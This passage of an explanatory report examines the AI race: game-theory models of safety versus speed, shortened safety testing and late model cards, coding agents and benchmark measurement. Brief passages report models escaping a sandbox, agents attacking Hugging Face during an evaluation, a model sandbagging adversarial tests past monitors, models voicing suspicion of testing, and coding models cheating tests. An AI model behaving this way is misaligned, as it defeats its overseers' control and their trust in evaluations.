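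*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) uses a game to study when such a rule would help. Each team needs W steps to win. In every round it plays SAFE, at a cost, or UNSAFE, which is v times as fast but risks a setback. Let B be the prize and p the chance that an unsafe team loses everything. If we ignore the small costs and profits along the way, two safe teams earn B/(2W) each per round, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p)vB/(2W) each. Two safe teams therefore earn more than two unsafe teams when p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

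But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE will choose UNSAFE as long as p is less than 1 − 1/(3v). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a more recent version of the game in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, which puts the two thresholds for p at 33 and 78 percent. Between them, each team chooses UNSAFE although both would gain if both chose SAFE, so a rule requiring safety helps. Above 78 percent, the teams choose SAFE without a rule, and below 33 percent, a rule would make them worse off.

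The case against a rule at low risk depends on the game's assumption that a setback harms only the unsafe team. If a disaster also harmed the public, a rule would be justified at a much lower level of risk.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Companies would hurry to some extent even without rivals, since earlier profits are worth more than later ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons they hurry. In Gan's model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they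 followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Gan considers two reasons rivalry speeds companies up. They compete for the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share depends on which cause is removed first, and averaged over both orders, the competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

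The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows that the contest would have to be strong to explain such a speed, but it can't show that the contest drives real companies.

In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies still race. They would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong's result, because teams in that model learn how far ahead a rival is but don't get its technology.

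### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who say that a company would lose too much by stopping usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an arms race as an example. Building weapons lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

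| Arms race | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| Company doesn't build | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Building is better in both columns, so both build and each loses 1.

Grace objects that an AI its makers can't control would also destroy the winner. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 if anyone builds it. A company that builds alone now has an equal chance of getting 9 or −11, an average of −1.

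| AI with a 50% risk of disaster | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Company doesn't build | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each company's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both companies building is still an equilibrium, but so is neither building, which both companies prefer. A company that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to build. With Grace's numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a company shouldn't build even if its rival does.

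These thresholds depend on how bad a disaster is compared with winning. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and the essay cites estimates at least that high from both Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. But W and D depend on what the person deciding stands to gain and lose. Grace pointed out in Time that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care much more than the public about which company wins, which would make their threshold higher.

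Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion from Grace. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a company faces the catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. The harm from the catastrophe therefore cancels out of its decision, leaving only the advantage of being first. Dziuda similarly argues in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a company that would suffer from the disaster either way may as well take part and hope to win.

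In Grace's second table, building is also the better choice once the rival builds. A company that holds back loses 10 whether the AI causes a disaster or the rival wins, while a company that builds too loses 6 on average. Grace and Tan disagree about whether a company has to take its rival's choice as given. Tan assumes that it does once a race is under way, but accepts that restraint can be stable before the race begins.

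Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can also be stable later. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the best AI moves further beyond what is safe. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Two firms at the safety threshold would then give up 10 percentage points of annual growth by keeping pace with safety, and would gain overall if racing carried a yearly risk above 10 percent. But firms may still race even when both would gain from restraint. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

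The companies are clearly hurrying, but that doesn't show which game-theoretic model describes their situation. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race hard even when racing isn't in their interest, because they have misjudged what they will get if they win.

### What to look for in real companies

Several observations would help to tell these views apart:

- What rivals do when one company credibly slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma they carry on, and in a stag hunt they slow down too. Gan's model predicts something in between.
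- How companies respond to a serious accident. If they are close to Grace's threshold, a higher estimate of the danger should make them readier to stop. Tan expects such warnings to have no effect.
- Whether companies welcome inspection. In a stag hunt a company gains by proving that it is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would rather have its rival inspected and keep its own work private.
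- When testing gets shorter. Armstrong's leader cuts safety as its lead shrinks. A company that is merely careless would cut testing even with no rival close behind.
- Which companies take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done.
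- What executives say privately about the odds of disaster. If internal documents put them far below what the same people say in public, the prisoner's dilemma becomes more plausible.

Public support for regulation is much less informative, because companies would want a rule in either game, to bind their rivals in a prisoner's dilemma or for reassurance in a stag hunt. Even a simultaneous slowdown could mislead, because two companies frightened by the same accident might each have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

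## ChatGPT, Gemini 3 and the time given to safety testing

In Armstrong's model of an AI race, the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Google and OpenAI have each declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over a product the other had just released. In the years between the two declarations, people who tested OpenAI's models complained of having too little time, and both companies published safety documents late.

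### Google's alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google regarded it as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reassigned teams from across the company to work on AI prototypes and products, aiming for a conference in May. Pichai later said he hadn't used the phrase himself, but he didn't deny that the code red had happened (Fortune, 2023).

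The reports cover what Google hurried in much more detail than what it postponed. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that Pichai upended existing plans and brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about speeding up AI development. According to press reports cited by The Decoder, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users, and planned over 20 AI products for 2023. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. On 20 April it announced that it was merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

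The New York Times reported in January 2023, citing an internal presentation, that Google had set up a faster route for reviewing whether AI products were fair and ethical, and would reconsider how much risk it was willing to take. This is the best evidence that ChatGPT changed how cautious Google was, as well as its product plans. It doesn't show which checks Google shortened, or whether any of them would have found a problem.

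### OpenAI's alarm over Gemini 3

Three years later the positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat ChatGPT on some benchmarks. Gemini had also gained 200 million users in three months, according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people with knowledge of the memo, reports that Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff on 1 December, declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

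OpenAI postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land. It temporarily moved staff to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. Fortune (2025) points out that the delayed projects included several sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red. She is surely right that OpenAI didn't build it in ten days, since *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' to Refocus ChatGPT* (Particle.news) reports that the memo already promised a new reasoning model for the following week. But OpenAI could have brought forward the launch of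 a nearly finished model, and we would need to know the launch date it had planned before 18 November to tell whether it did.

*OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* notes that the new model tied with Gemini 3 Pro on Artificial Analysis's coding index. Google's release had led OpenAI to change its plans within two weeks, at a real cost in expected revenue. But the postponed projects were all commercial products, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up any safety testing to catch up.

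### A single week for GPT-4o

The evidence on testing time mostly concerns OpenAI. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, which was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a July 2024 Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal. Three unnamed people told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

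A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests took a single week. He called this sufficient but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". The team had prepared by holding dry runs in the preceding weeks and scheduling human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

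The fallback was sensible because it would have let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests. But it would have helped only if someone noticed an alarming result in time. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI also says more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks. That can be true even if the final tests took only one week, because OpenAI used problems found in earlier versions to design tests for later ones.

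Google's developer conference began the day after the launch, so competition is a plausible reason for the date. But the people who spoke to the Post blamed OpenAI's leaders for the hurry and didn't mention a particular rival. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. That summer Altman also said OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* suggests this promise may have been partly aimed at critics.

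### From months to days

By April 2025, OpenAI's promise of more time looked doubtful. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that eight people, OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the change reckless.

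OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. This is plausible for tests with fixed questions and answers, which a computer can run and grade overnight. Testing would have to be about 26 times as fast to cover in one week what once took six months.

Companies can't speed up some tests much because people have to carry them out. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models help people with difficult biological research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages that describe participants working on a task for up to 16 hours before graders assessed their reports. A company can run more of these exercises at once, but it still needs time to find experts, prepare the model and interpret the results.

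The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the loss. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its testers had to develop many of their methods as they went. Later testers could reuse those methods. However, one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a single week of the same testing would have missed them. The claim comes from one unnamed person, but it is the most direct evidence in these reports that the lost time mattered.

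The complaints don't apply to every outside tester either. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. It checked for a few risks related to the model's autonomy, but did not assess whether the model was aligned or whether people could misuse it.

### Safety documents that came late

The dates of published documents are easier to check. OpenAI released its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) almost three months after the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Transformer observed that Google's announcement didn't mention safety, and contrasted this with the cards published by Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

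Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also promised separate reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May Google had replaced that sentence with one saying it might update its model cards.

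The longer report appeared in late June. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. According to Fortune (2025), Google replied that outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

| Model | Release | First model or system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
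| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None |

When a model card is late, people start using the model before customers and critics can see the test results. The delay doesn't prove that the company tested late, since staff may have finished the tests but not written them up. Competition can't fully explain the delays. Google was competing at least as hard in November as in March, when its card was late. Yet Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that alarmed OpenAI, to the day of its release. Criticism of the earlier delay may have helped. xAI went further than either company in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 with no safety report.

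### What outside testers get in 2026

Outside reviewers' time with a model before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The depth of their access also matters. Testers who see only the finished product may mistake a refusal for an inability, so they also need versions without the usual safeguards. They can interpret results better if they know how the company trained the model and what its own tests found. But that information could help competitors, and wider access makes a model easier to steal or copy. Competition can therefore limit what outsiders see even when it doesn't reduce their testing time.

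In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It gave outside testers different model versions, including some without harmlessness training, and used their findings in its launch decision. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

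Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 knowledge cutoff and came out on 1 September, so Anthropic had at most about three months to finish training and test it. GPT-4's testers reportedly had six months for testing alone. Anthropic could have tested earlier versions of Fable before June, but such tests can miss what a model learns late in training.

The next release had the same problem. UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November launch, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version, not the one Anthropic released. He agrees with most of Anthropic's risk decisions but complains that they come down to "vibes", and wants to know what test result would have changed them. More time for testing would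 be of limited use if nobody has decided in advance which results would change a decision.

OpenAI now tests models before its own staff can use them, as well as before customers can. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal deployment. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the outside evaluators UK AISI and Apollo Research also tested it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models that are still in training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Early access would make the number of days before launch a less useful measure of the time given to safety testing.

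The day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from training to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is the opposite of what the testers described in 2025, although the document doesn't show how long each review takes.

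The public record is clearer about when Google published its model cards than about how long outsiders had to test its models. The early preview of Gemini 4 Carbon could help cyber defenders protect their systems, but an independent safety evaluation would need to look for many other dangers and give evaluators a say before launch.

More testing time also won't help much if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to Futurum, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial testing without being detected by monitors designed to catch this.

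### What would show that short testing missed a hazard

The most useful record would be the day of testing on which testers found each serious problem. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular hazard every day, and take 30 days on average. They would miss it 79 percent of the time if they had one week, and almost never if they had six months. If automation tripled the speed of the search, they would still miss it about half the time in a week. The 30-day average is invented, and real searches probably slow down once testers have found the obvious problems, but companies could supply the real figures from their own records.

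Companies could also have the same testers continue for several months after a release. If a test they had planned but had no time to run then revealed a serious problem, that would be good evidence that the launch came too early. A problem found with a method invented after the release would not be good evidence of this. Better still, a company could give some teams one week with a model and others four weeks, and compare what they found.

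OpenAI's most serious known incident doesn't fit this pattern, because the danger came from the testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A longer evaluation in the same sandbox could have given the agents more time to do damage.

Outsiders would also need to know the developer's planned launch date and test schedule before a rival's release, and any changes made afterwards, to connect a missed hazard with competition. OpenAI must have had such a schedule for GPT-5.2 on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

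## The contest over coding agents

OpenAI's code red concerned ChatGPT, which it sells mainly to consumers. By then the companies were also competing over coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. Businesses pay well for these agents, and an AI company can use its own agents to help build its next model.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and passes back the results. Suppose a shop's invoices show the wrong date for customers in Japan. The agent would work roughly as follows:

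1. **Read.** The model asks the scaffold to search the repository, the folder that holds the program, for the code that prints dates.
2. **Plan.** It writes a short plan, such as converting each time to the customer's time zone before printing it.
3. **Edit.** It changes the relevant files.
4. **Test.** It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. It may first write a new test that reproduces the fault.
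5. **Revise.** If a test fails, the scaffold shows the model the error message, and the model tries again.

Each step of a task adds to the model's context, the text it can consider at once, and a long task can fill it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to shorten the history of its work when its context fills up, keeping the most important parts. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code already did something similar.

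### Why code suits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score code by running tests on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts this with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training weights each attempt by how far its score is from the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each passing attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failing one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A company therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that its latest model solves only some of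 the time.

Tests are also easy to cheat. A model can pass by deleting a failing test or by writing code that gives the right answer only for the test's inputs. Training rewards such cheating as much as a real fix unless somebody notices.

Coding agents appeal commercially because they can cost much less than human labor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's tools can do a coding task for $0.30 that would take a person an hour and cost about $30. He also thinks that coding agents matter more than mathematical ability for starting a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Much of that research consists of writing and running code, and Anthropic says Claude already writes most of the company's code.

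### From Claude Code to the newest models

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex in April, and Google with Gemini CLI in June. All three let a programmer give an agent instructions from the command line.

In November 2025 the three companies released new coding models within a week. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. OpenAI's timing reminded Willison of 2024, when its big announcements repeatedly coincided with Gemini releases. OpenAI may well have chosen the launch date because of the rivalry, but it must have trained the model before it saw the reaction to Gemini 3.

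Programmers noticed a real improvement that winter. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A METR researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for all of 2026 already looked much too conservative after a month.

A year later, the companies were selling agents that manage other agents. Gemini 4 Neon can direct several copies of the cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen, each working on a different part of a task. According to TecAdmin, Google says Hydrogen scores 57 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 18.2 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from the line Hydrogen replaced. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, and Opus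 5.5 scores 62.3 percent. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol trails Astra by at most half a point on FrontierCode 2.0 and costs roughly 80 percent less.

These figures come from three different tests, so they can't show which company leads. According to thezvi, the best Claude scores are similar to OpenAI's even in most of OpenAI's own charts.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tasks

For two years the companies' favourite coding test was SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code from before the bug was repaired, and succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. When researchers published the benchmark in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers check a sample of the tasks and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that the programmers judged solvable.

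By November 2025 the leading models were almost level, as the scores that Willison collected show:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 54.2% |

OpenAI's lead of 0.7 points on the first test amounts to three or four tasks out of 500. A score of about 77 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of nearly two points, so chance alone could explain the lead. The second test separates the same models much more clearly.

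In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that scores 84 percent could be close to the highest score it can fairly earn. A higher score might partly reflect memorization, since OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but another of its audits in 2026 found many faulty tasks in that benchmark too.

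Tests can also accept poor work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions. Correcting the faulty tests therefore wouldn't by itself show how often a model's work is good enough to use.

### METR's time horizons

Percentage scores also stop being informative once models approach 100%. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores on it.

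METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the results for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

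chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If b is 1, the model's 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

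*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first five values in this table, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) discusses the sixth. The last comes from The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
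| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on METR's newer tasks |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly threefold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or seventeenfold growth a year. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update, or tenfold growth a year.

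These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, although none of the models had changed. The growth could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that this will happen once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, because companies won't be able to keep increasing that share so quickly.

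METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used until November. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The longest task in that set took about 30 hours, according to Todd, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a few more successes on long tasks could have moved its estimate by many hours.

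On 20 November, METR published a new measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Growth has remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on.

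METR's measurements matter for safety as well as marketing, because METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the companies release new models faster than METR can measure them. METR's tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Does the work get done faster?

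Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed too few people, chosen from its own circle. METR agrees with much of the first point, acknowledging that its tasks are unusually tidy and that its testers know less about them than an employee would know about familiar work. Marcus argues that success half the time is a low standard, since a programmer still has to check everything an unreliable agent does.

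Data from inside the companies supports the critics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's older results would predict tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Familiarity can explain part of the gap, because an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but that would still leave a factor of three or four.

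Naam also argues that agents are improving at real work much more slowly than forecast, but this is true only of reliable success. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to those figures, puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two task lengths are weak evidence for a curve, especially at 80 percent, but they suggest that agents are getting better at hard tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

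The same weakness appears outside software. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models trying to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 each. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimates that a further 1 percent costs about $2,500 in human work. GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates that the best model was better value than people only on budgets up to $3,300, and that the weakest models were not better value on any budget. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to automate this kind of work before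 its agents could greatly speed up the development of its next model.

Studies of programmers have found more favourable results, though these depend on what is counted. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and co-authors, coding agents were associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

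The two results are compatible because writing code is only part of making software. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and deal with users. If writing code takes 40 percent of the time and an agent makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.35 times as fast. Programmers' impressions are a poor guide to the gain. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster.

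### Price cuts and refusals to supply

In November 2026, OpenAI cut its prices by a fifth to $8 and $40 per million tokens, within eight days of Anthropic cutting Fable's prices by a fifth to the same level. Falling costs may explain some of the cuts, but the timing of the match suggests that OpenAI was watching Anthropic closely. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10, and doubled both prices on 1 December.

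For coding agents, the price of cached input can matter more than these list prices. An agent sends the model nearly the same context at every step, and companies charge much less for text the model has just processed. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI cut this price by 60 percent, to $0.40 per million tokens. An agent that works for 100 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens uses 10 million input tokens. If all but 100,000 of those come from the cache and the agent writes 50,000 tokens, its bill falls from about $13.40 to $6.80. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, so the same session with Fable would cost about $4.80, before any charge for storing the context. Astra can still be cheaper if it needs fewer steps.

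Companies have also refused to supply models for rivals' products. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool company, at a few days' notice after reports that OpenAI was buying it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive.

OpenAI did much the same to Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose between different companies' models. After SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, OpenAI said in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November.

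Competition is clearly the main reason for both refusals, since each supplier refused only once a rival owned the customer, or was about to. Each was willing to lose sales to avoid helping a rival, which counts as enmity in Armstrong's model. The suppliers also had a more practical motive, because a rival that owns a popular coding tool can learn from the answers other companies' models give in it.

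The contest puts pressure on the limits companies place on security requests, though nothing above shows that a company weakened its safety practices to win programmers. Companies block some of these requests because the skills that let an agent repair software also help it break in. OpenAI admits that its safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models restrict some legitimate security work, and TecAdmin suggests that security teams may be better off with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's separate programme for them. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. It may have made its filters more accurate, but outsiders can't rule out that it loosened them without knowing how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

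## The contest over mathematics and reasoning tests

Mathematics, like code, suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers. Solving a famous open problem is also good publicity, because such problems have usually defeated experts for decades. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Google were competing on problems set for school students, and by the end of 2026 they and Anthropic were competing on the most famous open questions in mathematics.

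### The dispute over the 2025 Olympiad

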